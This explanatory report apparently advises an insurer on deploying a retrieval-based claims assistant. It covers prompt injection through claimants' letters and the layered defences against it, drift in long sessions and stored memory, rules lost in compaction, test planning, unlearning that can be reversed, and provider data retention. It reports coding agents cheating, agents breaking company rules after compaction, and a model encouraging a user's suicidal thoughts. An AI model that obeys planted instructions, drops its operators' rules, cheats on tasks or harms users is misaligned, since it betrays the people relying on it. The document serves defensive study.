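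Claims files are more exposed to planted instructions because they contain letters, repair estimates, brokers' emails and complaint tickets, many of them from people with money at stake. The search is also very likely to select a claimant's upload when a handler asks about that claim. And the claimant learns the decision, so someone whose first attempt fails can send another document.

Other attackers don't need to know anything about the insurer. Anthropic points out that they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every assistant that summarises them. If 0.1% of attempts succeed, a thousand emails would produce one success on average. Private business data has also been vulnerable in practice. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's own emails and files. The flaw let an indirect injection extract data without the user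 doing anything.

A no-training commitment doesn't create this exposure. Fine-tuning a private copy of the model on the insurer's manual could move the insurer's rules into the weights, but the assistant would still have to read each new letter from a claimant in its context to answer questions about it. The risk comes from having an assistant read outsiders' text, which the insurer would want under any of the arrangements.

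The exposure depends on how the insurer sets up retrieval. If a handler pastes in one letter, an instruction planted in it can affect only that conversation. If the assistant searches every claims file for every question, one claimant's letter could turn up in an answer about somebody else's claim. Restricting each search to the manual and the claim in question would prevent most of that and limit the private data an injection could reach.

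### Safeguards around the model

OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Developers therefore add safeguards that still work when the model makes a mistake.

A warning in the system prompt is the easiest defense to add. McCauley and colleagues tried brief and detailed warnings that tool results are untrusted, and found that the benefit depended on the model and on how the conflicting instruction arrived, so the insurer would need to test its own warning on its own model.

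A second check can use a model's existing ability to recognise conflicts in its context. Kariyappa and Suh had a model either look only for these conflicts or review a draft response before the user saw it. With GPT-5.3, this cut violations of the hierarchy by up to 86% for fixed attacks and 45% for attacks that adapted to the check. On AgentDojo, a public test of injections against tool-using models, it reduced successful attacks on Gemma-4-31B from 3.69% to zero without making the model less useful. Reviewing drafts slows every answer, while a check that runs alongside the main response adds little delay but misses violations that appear only in the final answer.

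Anthropic runs probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and in some products adds a classifier that can block dangerous actions. In a web browsing test with 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each, the combination reduced the success rate of attacks on Fable 5.1 from 2.64% to zero. Against the adaptive coding attacker, the probes alone cut the success rate of individual attempts from 57% to 13%, but with 200 tries, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

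The most dependable protection is to limit what the assistant can do. Anthropic warns that any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act on a user's behalf. The insurer could let its assistant read claims files but not send emails or approve payments, or it could require a handler to confirm each one. A successful injection could then still distort an answer, but it couldn't send the files to anyone. For large payments, the handler should also read the original estimate before relying on the assistant's summary.

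## How behaviour drifts over long sessions and stored memory

A claims handler may spend an afternoon working through claims in a single session with the insurer's assistant. The retrieved passages, the assistant's answers and the handler's corrections stay in the context unless the software removes them. This context can change the assistant's behaviour during the session, even though its weights stay the same.

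### How an answer becomes part of the next context

Suppose the assistant wrongly tells the handler that a policy excludes burst pipes. When the handler then asks for a letter to the claimant, the assistant receives its own mistake along with the request, and will probably write a rejection. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop in which a model relies more and more on its earlier inferences and less on the user's latest message. Yao presents no data, so experiments are needed to test whether the loop keeps strengthening.

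A long session eventually fills the context window, and most software then replaces old text with a summary, which engineers call compaction. According to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, this usually happens when the window is 90% to 95% full:

1. The software asks the model to summarise the work so far.
2. It discards the existing context.
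3. It starts a new context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

Some versions of summarisation keep more of the original text. The one in *RECAP* (2026) also keeps the original task and the agent's most recent action with its result. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a summary as a prediction of what the session will need, because the model has to choose what to keep before it knows what comes next.

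Stored memory carries text from one session to another. *PersistBench* (2026) represents a user's memory as a set of short statements, M = {m₁, …, mₙ}. In the simplest design, the software puts all of them before each new question q, so the model receives

p = [M ‖ q]

where ‖ means that the software joins the two texts. Memory lets an assistant adapt to a user over months without any training, so a no-training commitment doesn't rule it out.

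### Asking the same question twice

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues asked models the same question before and after a task. Some models debated another model for ten rounds about moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests. Others read political texts of up to 80,000 words, or researched the same texts on the web, and answered questions on 51 political issues.

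The researchers measured stated beliefs by having the model choose between two opposing statements, and behaviour by what it did in a task, such as approving or denying applications at a border checkpoint. The table shows how often each changed, with stated beliefs first.

| Model | After debate | After reading | After research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% / 40.6% | 13.5% / 10.1% | 1.7% / 9.9% |
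| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% / 40.0% | 18.4% / 17.8% | 10.6% / 14.9% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2% / 23.3% | 10.8% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 13.0% / 25.6% | 9.5% / 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% / 23.9% | 12.2% / 9.1% | 10.1% / 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% / 17.8% | 6.7% / 15.6% | 5.3% / 10.8% |

Research probably changed fewer stated beliefs than reading because the research agents mostly collected short excerpts and summaries.

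Stated beliefs and behaviour often changed by different amounts. Geng and colleagues suggest that actions also depend on the demands of the task and on safety constraints. The scoring method may matter as much, because another model, GPT-5-mini, classified which position each action implied. In one example, an agent denied entry to an applicant who had no documents, and GPT-5-mini classified this as support for stricter immigration controls. An agent could make the same decision just by applying the checkpoint's rules.

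Some of the changes could also be ordinary variation, since models don't always give the same answer twice. The three-stage design has no control in which a model answers again with nothing in between. Geng and colleagues ran the debates three times, which makes the averages steadier but doesn't show how many answers would have changed anyway.

For the political questions, the change after research probably puts a rough upper limit on random variation. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated beliefs after research, so most of the 13.5% it changed after reading is likely to be a real effect. By the same reasoning, reading accounts for at least 16 points of Grok 4's 27.2%. The behaviour figures are less convincing because Grok and Gemini changed about a quarter of their actions after either activity, even though reading gave them much more text. A high level of random variation would produce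 the same pattern.

The debates have no such comparison. If a model independently chose one of two statements with probability p each time, it would change its answer with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. GPT-5's 54.7% is just above that limit, and the figure rose to 72.7% when the other model argued mainly from facts and data. Noise alone can't plausibly explain the GPT-5 results, but it could account for part of the 24.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, especially because the researchers chose safety requests on which the models disagreed.

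### Drift that sets in early

Several experiments found that context pulls a model away from its usual behaviour early in a long session and that the change then levels off, so the worst answers need not come at the end.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real sessions in which people worked with AI agents, mostly on software. They copied the context at several points and used each copy to ask the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. They then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. In one case, the model said it had no preference after the filler but chose Python after the real session.

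A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched an assistant's usual manner. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session. The gap was at least 0.3 for 17 of 23 models given the same session. It was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and close to zero for Claude Opus 4.1. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none, with Claude Fable 5.1 in between.

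These models mostly changed in tone and in their willingness to express preferences. When asked what they were, they answered much as they normally would. The measured size of the drift also depended on the judge. Across all the sessions, five judge models disagreed even on whether the average gap was positive or negative, though they agreed on which models drifted most. Naming a favourite programming language doesn't mean an assistant has lost its trained values, and Ding and colleagues did not test whether the drifted models refused fewer harmful requests. One session did cause a practical problem, because several Claude models afterwards ignored an instruction to give a single command with no explanation more often.

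Compaction did not reset the drift. Over 169 compactions, the average gap changed by only 0.03. A likely reason is that the drift doesn't depend on the details of the session. Shuffled text from the same session and text from an unrelated session had a similar effect, and the summary that compaction produces is still about coding work.

A short exchange inserted before the question restored the usual manner in nearly all the models. But the exchange included a reminder that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which almost answers some of the test questions. On other formatting tasks, an exchange with the same structure but no mention of the model's identity worked just as well. The method seems to be a general way of getting a model to attend to instructions, which may be all a business needs.

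A model's own earlier verdicts can also affect its next one. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models answer yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals, either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The history changed the probability of an answer by about five percentage points on average, and 5 earlier questions had about as much effect as 50. Temkit also measured the ordinary variation in answers, which Geng and colleagues left out, by repeating each condition ten times. Without any history, the repeated answers agreed about 97% of the time.

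The direction of the effect is less certain. Temkit concludes that models follow their earlier verdicts, but by the paper's formula, "yes" became more common after both kinds of history. A separate test of two models' answer probabilities showed the same. Items that a model had already answered inconsistently shifted about three times as much as those it always answered the same way. If an insurer has a hundred claims assessed in one session, the borderline ones are therefore the main concern. Temkit recommends a new context for each item.

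### The latest message and the whole conversation

The subject of a conversation can affect drift more than its length does. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far three open models moved from their assistant persona, the helpful character that post-training gives them. They recorded each model's average internal state when it answered as itself and when it played other characters, from a list of 275 that included a consultant and a ghost. The difference between the two averages is a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A model near the assistant end is in its usual character.

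Simulated users then held conversations of up to 15 turns with the models. The models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away from it when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. This suggests that a practical question can bring a drifting model back. However, the latest message depends partly on the earlier conversation, since a user who has spent an hour describing their distress is likely to continue. Questions from claims handlers resemble those in the safer conversations, but the messages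 a chat service receives from claimants who have just lost their homes may not.

Lu and colleagues reduced the drift by keeping the model's internal state from moving too far along the axis. If h is the state at one layer, v the axis scaled to length 1, and τ the lowest position allowed, the correction is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position. If it is 2 and τ is 5, the minimum is −3, and the correction adds 3v, which raises the position to 5. If the position is already above 5, nothing changes. The method cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a harmful persona, and it did not lower scores on four ability tests. Like activation steering, it is available to the provider but not to API customers.

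Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, offer a general model of levelling off. They measured how much a model's predictions differed from those of GPT-4.1, which knew the user's original goal, and related the change at each turn to the current difference D:

change in D = a + bD + noise

If b is negative, a large difference tends to shrink, and D settles around −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated level was 20.4, or 17.6 when the model was reminded of its goal at two points. The evidence for a stable level is limited because the conversations lasted only about ten turns, and in such a short series, random noise tends to make b negative even when nothing pulls D back. The benefit of reminders doesn't depend on the equation, but the tests used only three older open models.

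### Rules that disappear from summaries

Instruction loss accumulates over repeated summaries. Salle and colleagues gave coding agents three rules against cheating, such as not downloading the original program they had to rebuild. On average, the first summary left out about one rule, the tenth almost two, and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the previous one, so an omitted rule can't return unless something outside the summary restores it.

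In 44 real coding sessions, summaries of the conversation lost 6% of users' requests for features, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. A model can recover much of its task from the files it has been editing, but an instruction not to touch a file may exist only in the conversation. Losing a rule doesn't always cause a violation, though. Where agents cheated in these experiments, they had started before the first summary.

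*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested the effect of lost rules more directly. In one scenario, an assistant was told not to email anyone outside the company, completed a long series of ordinary tasks, and was then asked to email an outside lawyer. Seven models never broke such rules when the full conversation was in the context. After the conversation was compacted into a summary once, they broke them 30% of the time, compared with 47% when they had never been given a rule. There were no violations when the summary kept the rule, and a 38% violation rate when it left the rule out.

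Violations of company rules rose from 0% to 50%, but violations of safety norms that models also learn in training, such as not disclosing personal data, rose only to 6%. Summarising the context can't remove a value stored in the weights, but a customer's own rules usually exist only in the context, so relying on retrieval instead of training makes them easier to lose.

The effect of compaction also depends on where the rule appears in the context. Compaction had no effect on compliance when the company rule was in the system message, which the software preserved, but it raised violations by 33 points when the rule came from a tool's output, as retrieved passages often do. If the insurer's ban on discussing a claim with third parties reaches the model only as a retrieved page of the manual, the summary may keep the details of the claim and drop the ban.

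Chen's summaries were deliberately short, and longer ones led to fewer violations, which averaged 7% with a 300-word limit and 28% with a 15-word limit. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) reports that even when prompted to keep safety rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preserved only 53% of them after one round of compaction and 10% by the fifth.

The remedy is simple when the insurer knows which rules matter. Chen had the software restore the rule to the context after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens and eliminated violations. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) likewise found a violation rate of 0% when compaction preserved the limits on an agent's authority and 87% when it omitted them.

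The evidence that drift accumulates is compatible with the evidence that it levels off, because the two concern different kinds of change. Tone and general attitude seem to adjust quickly to the kind of text in the context, after which more of the same text adds little. For instance, once a model has reached the top of an S-shaped evidence curve, further examples can hardly change its behaviour. New arguments, however, can keep having an effect. When Geng and colleagues extended persuasion from two rounds to ten, stated beliefs changed early and then steadied, but behaviour kept changing. Longer conservative texts also generally changed more answers, whereas progressive texts had most of their effect early. A short test may therefore be enough to detect a change in tone, but lost rules can go unnoticed until a session has been compacted several times.

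### Preferences that follow the user

Starting a new session clears the old conversation, but the software may immediately add stored memories to the new context. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether irrelevant personal preferences affected professional tasks. In one of 105 scenarios, a user asked an agent to merge a large product catalogue, and the agent's memory included the user's liking for skimming novels. This preference was unrelated to catalogues, but it could lead the agent to choose a quick check of the data instead of a thorough one.

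The researchers measured the share of important settings that became worse than they were without memory. Across eight models, this share was 38% to 83% with biased memories and 5% to 12% with neutral ones. The researchers had refined the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, so these figures show how severe drift can get rather than how common it is. When they swapped in memories written for other scenarios, the effect was 85% as large for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% as large for GPT-5.4.

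Memory software can make the problem worse by storing a preference without its original context. "Likes to skim novels" might become "prefers quick reviews", which sounds relevant to almost any task. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can also change the strength of a stored preference. An insurer's assistant could learn that a handler likes short emails and later omit a paragraph about appeal rights from a letter to a claimant.

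Instructions and filters only partly solve the problem. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of settings with worse results from 50% to 33%. A separate filter removed every biased memory from the original scenarios. In harder cases, where judging relevance took some reasoning, it kept only 61% of the useful memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. For a claims assistant, the insurer could avoid most of this problem by storing little beyond the handler's role and open cases, though the assistant would be somewhat less convenient to use.

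### When a changed answer is a fault

An assistant used for claims work should change its answers when relevant new evidence arrives. If it says that a policy doesn't cover a house that stood empty for six weeks, and the handler then uploads a neighbour's letter saying that the owner slept there every weekend, it should reconsider. The assistant is at fault if its answer changes because it has just rejected ten other claims, which are irrelevant to this one, or only because the summary made during compaction left out a rule.

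When an answer changes during a long session, the handler can often tell whether the evidence or something else in the session caused the change by opening a new session and supplying only the question, the applicable rules and the relevant evidence. If the new session also gives the changed answer, the evidence probably explains the change. If it gives the old answer, something else in the long session is more likely to be the cause. Repeating the test a few times would help rule out ordinary variation. The test can't show which answer is correct, because a false document could produce the same wrong answer in both sessions.

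By this standard, the results from Geng and colleagues are mixed. A model that hears a good argument about a moral dilemma may be right to change its mind, so the 54.7% is not a failure rate. But each opponent began with the opposite view, and GPT-5 changed sides so often that it may have been deferring to whoever argued with it. The changes after reading are harder to justify. In a smaller test, the researchers hid the 200 sentences most closely related to each political question, and Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts. They conclude that the texts' general outlook mattered more than any specific information about the issue. An insurer would want its assistant to respond to the facts in a file without adopting its writer's outlook.

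## How far each route can be tested in advance and undone

When the insurer fine-tunes a private copy of a model, it can test the copy for a month before release, and the weights will be the same a year later. A retrieval assistant combines the provider's weights with a corpus, which changes whenever somebody edits the manual or adds a letter to a claims file. But the insurer can see which passages the assistant received and delete a bad one, which it can't do with something a model has learned.

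A fine-tuned copy's behaviour can still vary with its context, even though its weights are fixed. It can pass ordinary tests and then misbehave on prompts that resemble its training data. A manual that changes every quarter would also require a new copy every quarter, which the insurer would have to test.

### How many combinations a test would have to cover

Suppose the corpus has 4,000 passages and the search returns five for each question. The number of different sets it could return is

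(4000 × 3999 × 3998 × 3997 × 3996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.5 × 10¹⁵

Testing every possible set of passages, at a thousand sets a second, would take about 270,000 years. If the search returned 20 passages, there would be about 4 × 10⁵³ sets.

These figures greatly overstate the problem. Almost none of the sets will ever occur, because all the passages in a set must match the same question, and no sensible question matches pages on burst pipes, stolen bicycles, subsidence, staff holidays and chewed carpets all at once. If handlers ask 50,000 questions a year and each triggers one search, the assistant will receive at most 50,000 sets in that time.

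The insurer can test a random sample of those questions. If the assistant fails on a share p of them, the chance of seeing no failures in n sampled questions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. So if the assistant fails on none of 3,000 sampled questions, the insurer can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 0.1%, however large the corpus is.

A rate of 0.1% would still mean 50 bad answers a year. The estimate also assumes that future questions and documents resemble the sampled ones, and it doesn't cover an attacker, who looks for the rare question or document that causes a failure.

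A fine-tuned copy also needs testing on a sample of prompts, since nobody can test every possible one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tests before release cannot anticipate every failure and that benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. It cites a study in which fine-tuning models to sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, although they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. An insurer that fine-tunes a copy to write kinder letters could miss new errors in the copy's advice unless it tests the copy on its own questions.

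### What carries over from tests without documents

Most published safety results come from models without retrieval, so a business choosing a model needs to know how well those results predict its safety with retrieval. The ranking of models seems to carry over best. When An and colleagues added Wikipedia passages, the three least safe of their eleven models stayed in the same order at the bottom. Llama-2-7B fell from first to fourth. The main exception was Gemma-7B, which rose from sixth to second, largely because it handled documents badly.

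Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested five models and found the same two safest with and without documents. But Qwen-2.5-7B, the third safest without documents, was the least safe when given documents on the subject of a harmful question. It is therefore reasonable to use a published ranking to draw up a shortlist, but not to make the final choice.

Adding retrieved documents greatly changed both the rates of unsafe answers and the kinds of harm. Without documents, Llama-3-8B was weakest on malware and on legal and financial advice. With them, it also gave unsafe answers on subjects like misinformation and political campaigning, where it had previously been safe. Other models changed in different ways with the same passages, so a tester can't apply one correction to every model. Many of the questions that led to unsafe answers without documents still did so with them, so faults found in ordinary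 tests are worth fixing.

Testers also use adversarial prompts, written to get past a model's refusals. An and colleagues found that prompts designed for a model without documents mostly failed once the model was given some. Prompts designed around one set of documents did better, but were less effective when the search returned a different set. This helps defenders a little but makes testing harder. A business that reuses a standard list of such prompts could conclude that its assistant is robust when the prompts failed only because they don't suit a retrieval system.

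### How answers change with the corpus

*Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026) measured how much a model's answers change when only the search corpus grows. A DeepSeek model answered 400 general-knowledge questions, using eight web documents for each. The search first covered one part of a large web collection, then all seven.

To allow for ordinary variation, Ning and Li collected two answers to every question with each corpus. Answers differed in meaning 10.9% of the time when the corpus was the same and 21.1% of the time when it was different, so changing the corpus accounted for about 10.25 percentage points.

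Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, so a business that tracked accuracy alone would have seen almost no change. In 800 comparisons, 46 answers stopped matching the reference answer and 34 started to, so their effects on accuracy mostly cancelled out. Another 155 changed from one non-matching answer to another, which doesn't affect accuracy.

On 40 of the 400 questions, the model consistently gave one answer with the small corpus and a different one with the large corpus. Asked about Darth Vader's ship, it named the *Devastator* twice with the small corpus and the *Executor* twice with the large one. Some changes were improvements, as when the model went from not knowing who played a television character to naming the right actor.

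The expansion in this experiment left an average of only 1.19 of the eight evidence documents the same, so a quarterly revision of a claims manual would probably change far fewer answers. On 200 questions from another test, the change due to the corpus was only 2.1 points. The questions were about facts, so the results don't show how often an update would change a refusal. Still, Ning and Li seem right that "an index rebuild can be a behavioral release", and businesses that test new software before releasing it should also test a new corpus before releasing it.

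*When Knowledge Changes* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) tested smaller changes, either to the corpus and its search settings or to the retrieved text, and checked whether the answer responded as it should. For example, adding irrelevant text should not affect an answer, but changing the relevant figure should. A tester can check this without knowing the correct answer, which is useful for a business with thousands of documents.

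Across 28,500 altered versions, the answers broke the expected pattern 4.9% to 10.2% of the time, depending on the dataset and where the researchers made the change. Adding a statement that contradicted the original caused the most failures, at 11.5% to 27.6%. Switching to a larger embedding model also caused failures in 13.6% of cases on one set of financial questions, but in none on another.

These systems normally retrieved only one passage per question, so they were probably more fragile than an assistant that receives 20. Retrieving more passages, using a stronger model and reranking the results together fixed 43% of the failures.

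### Deleting a page

If the insurer finds the repealed disclosure rule in its manual, it can delete the page so that later searches can't return it. It also has to delete any other copies, including the overlapping chunk next to the page, old letters that quote the rule, and summaries or stored memories that repeat it. Deletion can't correct letters already sent, but the insurer can use the log of retrieved passages to find which answers to review.

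Information from deleted text can survive in the database's files. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) examined three implementations of a common type of search database and found that they typically marked an embedding as deleted but left it on disk, where someone with access to the raw files could reconstruct information from it. The paper's remedy is to encrypt the embeddings and destroy the key when a customer asks for deletion. The leftover data is a privacy problem more than an alignment problem, because the assistant no longer receives the deleted passage.

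Deleting a passage can also change which other passages the search returns. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) reports that removing a record shifted the remaining results more than removing other records from the same group did, and that none of the remedies tested eliminated the effect. Some shift is unavoidable, since another passage must replace the deleted one. The insurer should therefore rerun its tests after deleting pages as well as after adding them.

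### Removing what a model has learned

A fine-tuned copy is harder to correct because training spreads the influence of each page over many weights. The only certain way to remove a page's influence is to discard the copy and fine-tune the original model again without that page. An insurer can usually afford this for a private copy trained on a few thousand examples, if it has kept the rest of the training data. It must also still be able to buy fine-tuning. OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning, so an OpenAI customer that finds a fault in its copy may have to stop using the copy.

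Retraining a shared model from scratch for every deletion request would be far too expensive, so researchers have developed unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. One common approach reverses the usual training step, moving the weights to θ + η∇L instead of θ − η∇L to make an answer less likely. Other terms in the loss are meant to preserve the rest of the model's knowledge.

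Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, found that unlearning can hide information without erasing it. They trained a model to memorise invented personal details of 400 people, including postcodes, and then applied unlearning to some of them. After one version of the method, the model typically produced nonsense when asked for a postcode. But the researchers recovered up to 97% of the unlearned postcodes by choosing, for each character, the letter or digit that the model rated least likely, because unlearning had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the ranking.

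That audit required access to the model's internal probabilities, which ordinary users don't have. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, recovered information through questions alone. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on facts about 200 fictitious authors, then used four unlearning methods to make it forget two of those authors. Several methods scored above 0.91 on a standard measure of forgetting, where 1 is the best score. Yet when a second model kept rewording the questions, 72.8% to 84.3% of the responses revealed information the first model was meant to forget, compared with 87.5% before unlearning.

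The exact percentages are uncertain because the test covered only 40 questions about two authors and used an automated judge that counted partial answers as leaks. People who checked ten of the judge's decisions agreed with seven. But the small difference between the model before and after unlearning is hard to reconcile with the high scores for forgetting.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* that forgotten information can also return with further training. Their own method resists this substantially better. *BLADE* (2026) describes another newer method that leaks almost nothing in standard tests but still does worse when researchers retrain the model on the forgotten data. This test is demanding because training on the data would teach it to any model. A business that fine-tunes a model after unlearning should repeat the checks.

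Bengio and colleagues add that unlearning can have unintended effects on a model's other abilities. In these experiments, researchers mostly tried to remove facts, and an attitude may be easier or harder to remove. Training on a few safety examples can restore lost refusals, but a tendency to discourage claimants could still appear when prompts resemble the old letters. For now, the insurer can remove a document's influence much more reliably from a corpus than from weights, unless it can retrain the copy.

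### Tracing an answer to its source

Retrieval software can record which passages the model received for each answer. If an insurer's assistant wrongly rejects a claim, the insurer can check the record and may find that the model received a repealed rule. A fine-tuned model leaves no such record, because thousands of training examples may have contributed to the answer.

The record shows what the model received but not what it used, and citations don't establish that either. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) describes how a model can answer from memory and then cite a passage that happens to support the answer, so the citation is correct even though the passage wasn't the source. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that people generally assume a cited document influenced the answer without checking whether it did. *Cited but Unused* (2026) also treats where an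 answer came from and whether the citation supports it as separate questions.

An and colleagues gave models five irrelevant passages and told them to answer harmless questions using only those passages. Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8% correctly, so it must have been using what it learned in training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1.9% correctly. A record of retrieved passages is therefore better evidence of where an answer came from for some models than for others.

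To find out whether a passage affected an answer, the insurer can remove it and ask the question again, several times if the answers vary. It should also remove duplicates and overlapping chunks, or the same sentence may still appear in the context. The equivalent check on a fine-tuned copy would require training another copy without the suspect example.

### Controlling who can see what

With retrieval, software can check a handler's permissions before the search and leave out files the handler isn't allowed to read. Everyone who uses a fine-tuned copy gets the same weights, so the insurer would need a separate copy for each level of access.

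Without permission checks, retrieval can expose the corpus to anyone who can ask a question. In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built assistants on collections of private emails and medical conversations and tried to extract the contents through ordinary queries. With the emails and GPT-3.5-turbo, 116 of 250 prompts made the model copy retrieved text word for word. Summarising the passages first cut leakage by about half when the researchers were collecting whatever they could, but had little effect when they wanted specific information. Newer models may refuse more of these requests, but permission checks are safer because a model can't repeat a passage it never received.

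Zeng and colleagues also found that retrieval made models less likely to reveal their training data. They tested GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open model whose training data included a public archive of emails from the energy company Enron. Their prompts extracted 245 email addresses from the model alone and two when it also received Wikipedia passages. The number of training texts that the model substantially reproduced fell from 213 to 70.

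Later work suggests that this protection is weaker in conversation. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua, 2026) tested three older open models in ten-turn conversations. Retrieval reduced disclosure of contact details from the training data by 74% to 83% when the software cleared the conversation after each turn, but by only 26% to 38% when it kept the full history. Keeping just one previous turn removed most of the benefit.

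Random passages of the same length produced most of the reduction when the history was cleared, and about half or more when it was kept. Much of the protection therefore comes from having extra text in the context, whatever it contains. An insurer that combines retrieval with a model fine-tuned on claimants' letters shouldn't count on the retrieved passages to keep those letters private. Its privacy tests should include conversations as well as single questions.

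### A test plan for the insurer

The insurer has to run most of these tests itself, because the provider may never see the corpus. A workable plan has five steps:

1. Fix the system. The insurer should choose a dated model version that the provider won't silently replace. It should record the system prompt, chunk size, embedding model and number of passages, and keep a copy of the corpus as it stood on the day of the test.

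2. Sample real questions. Six hundred random questions from the handlers' logs, with no failures, would put the failure rate below about 0.5%. But a fault that affects one question in a thousand would escape a sample of that size 55% of the time. Rare and serious subjects, such as fraud and recent changes in the law, therefore need their own sets of questions, and so do harmful requests. Some questions should come late in a long session, and lawyers should check the expected answers on points of law.

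3. Add two controls. The assistant should answer each question with the passages that the search finds, with no documents, and with random passages of similar length, at least twice in each condition. A harmful answer that appears in all three conditions points to the model or the system prompt. One that appears only with the retrieved passages points to their content or subject. A correct answer about the manual with random passages suggests that the model is relying on memory. Testers should count refusals to help separately from replies that the documents lack the information, because random passages produce many of the latter.

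4. Test any private copy in the same way. The insurer should add prompts that resemble the copy's training data, with and without retrieved passages, and compare the results with those of the original model.

5. Retest after changes. When the manual changes, the insurer can rerun the search for its stored questions, which costs little, and pick out those that now retrieve different passages. The assistant should answer these twice with the old corpus and twice with the new one, so that testers can subtract ordinary variation. A person should read every answer that has changed consistently. If the new manual extends the ombudsman deadline to twelve months, answers about the deadline should change and answers about burst pipes should not.

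A new model version, system prompt, embedding model or chunk size calls for the full set of tests, since any of these can change answers drawn from any part of the corpus. Claims files are harder to manage because new letters arrive every day and the insurer can't run the full set after each one. It could instead test a fresh random sample of claims questions every week. It could also keep the previous version of the manual so it can revert to it if necessary.

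## What data-isolation rules hide from the model's provider

The insurer can test its assistant because it has the manual, the handlers' questions and the answers. Data-isolation rules keep much of this evidence from the provider, which is the only party that can retrain the underlying model.

A training ban stops the provider from training on failures that happen in customers' contexts. If the assistant helps a forger because the search added a page about invoices to the request, the provider can't add that exchange to its safety training, even if it knows about it. A retention limit stops the provider from comparing sessions. If the forger asks about invoice layouts on Monday and about insurers' checks on Thursday, a provider that deletes each exchange after answering can't connect the two.

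A rule against training on customer data can exist without a rule against retaining it, and vice versa. From June 2026, Anthropic kept business customers' exchanges with its most capable models for 30 days but still didn't train on them. A customer with zero data retention (ZDR) for its ordinary traffic could still send the provider a few chosen failures to train on.

Both losses matter most for rare failures. If a fault affects one answer in 100,000, an insurer whose handlers ask 50,000 questions a year will see it about once every two years and may well dismiss it as a fluke. A provider that could examine the answers of a thousand such customers would have about 500 cases a year. It would still need a way to find them, because wrong answers aren't labelled in the logs.

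### The dispute over 30 days of records

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days whenever a business used Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) had to turn retention on in any workspace where they wanted to use these models. Banks, hospitals and law firms objected, and Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar one, but called it essential for catching attacks spread over many requests.

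On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) rather than follow Anthropic. PSP looks for patterns across exchanges without giving OpenAI's staff access to them. A day later, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let businesses hold the required records in their own cloud accounts (Popular AI, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*).

Anthropic announced that system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use the new models with ZDR. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, this temporary arrangement applies to a customer's internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it. Some products built on Claude may also extend it to their own business customers.

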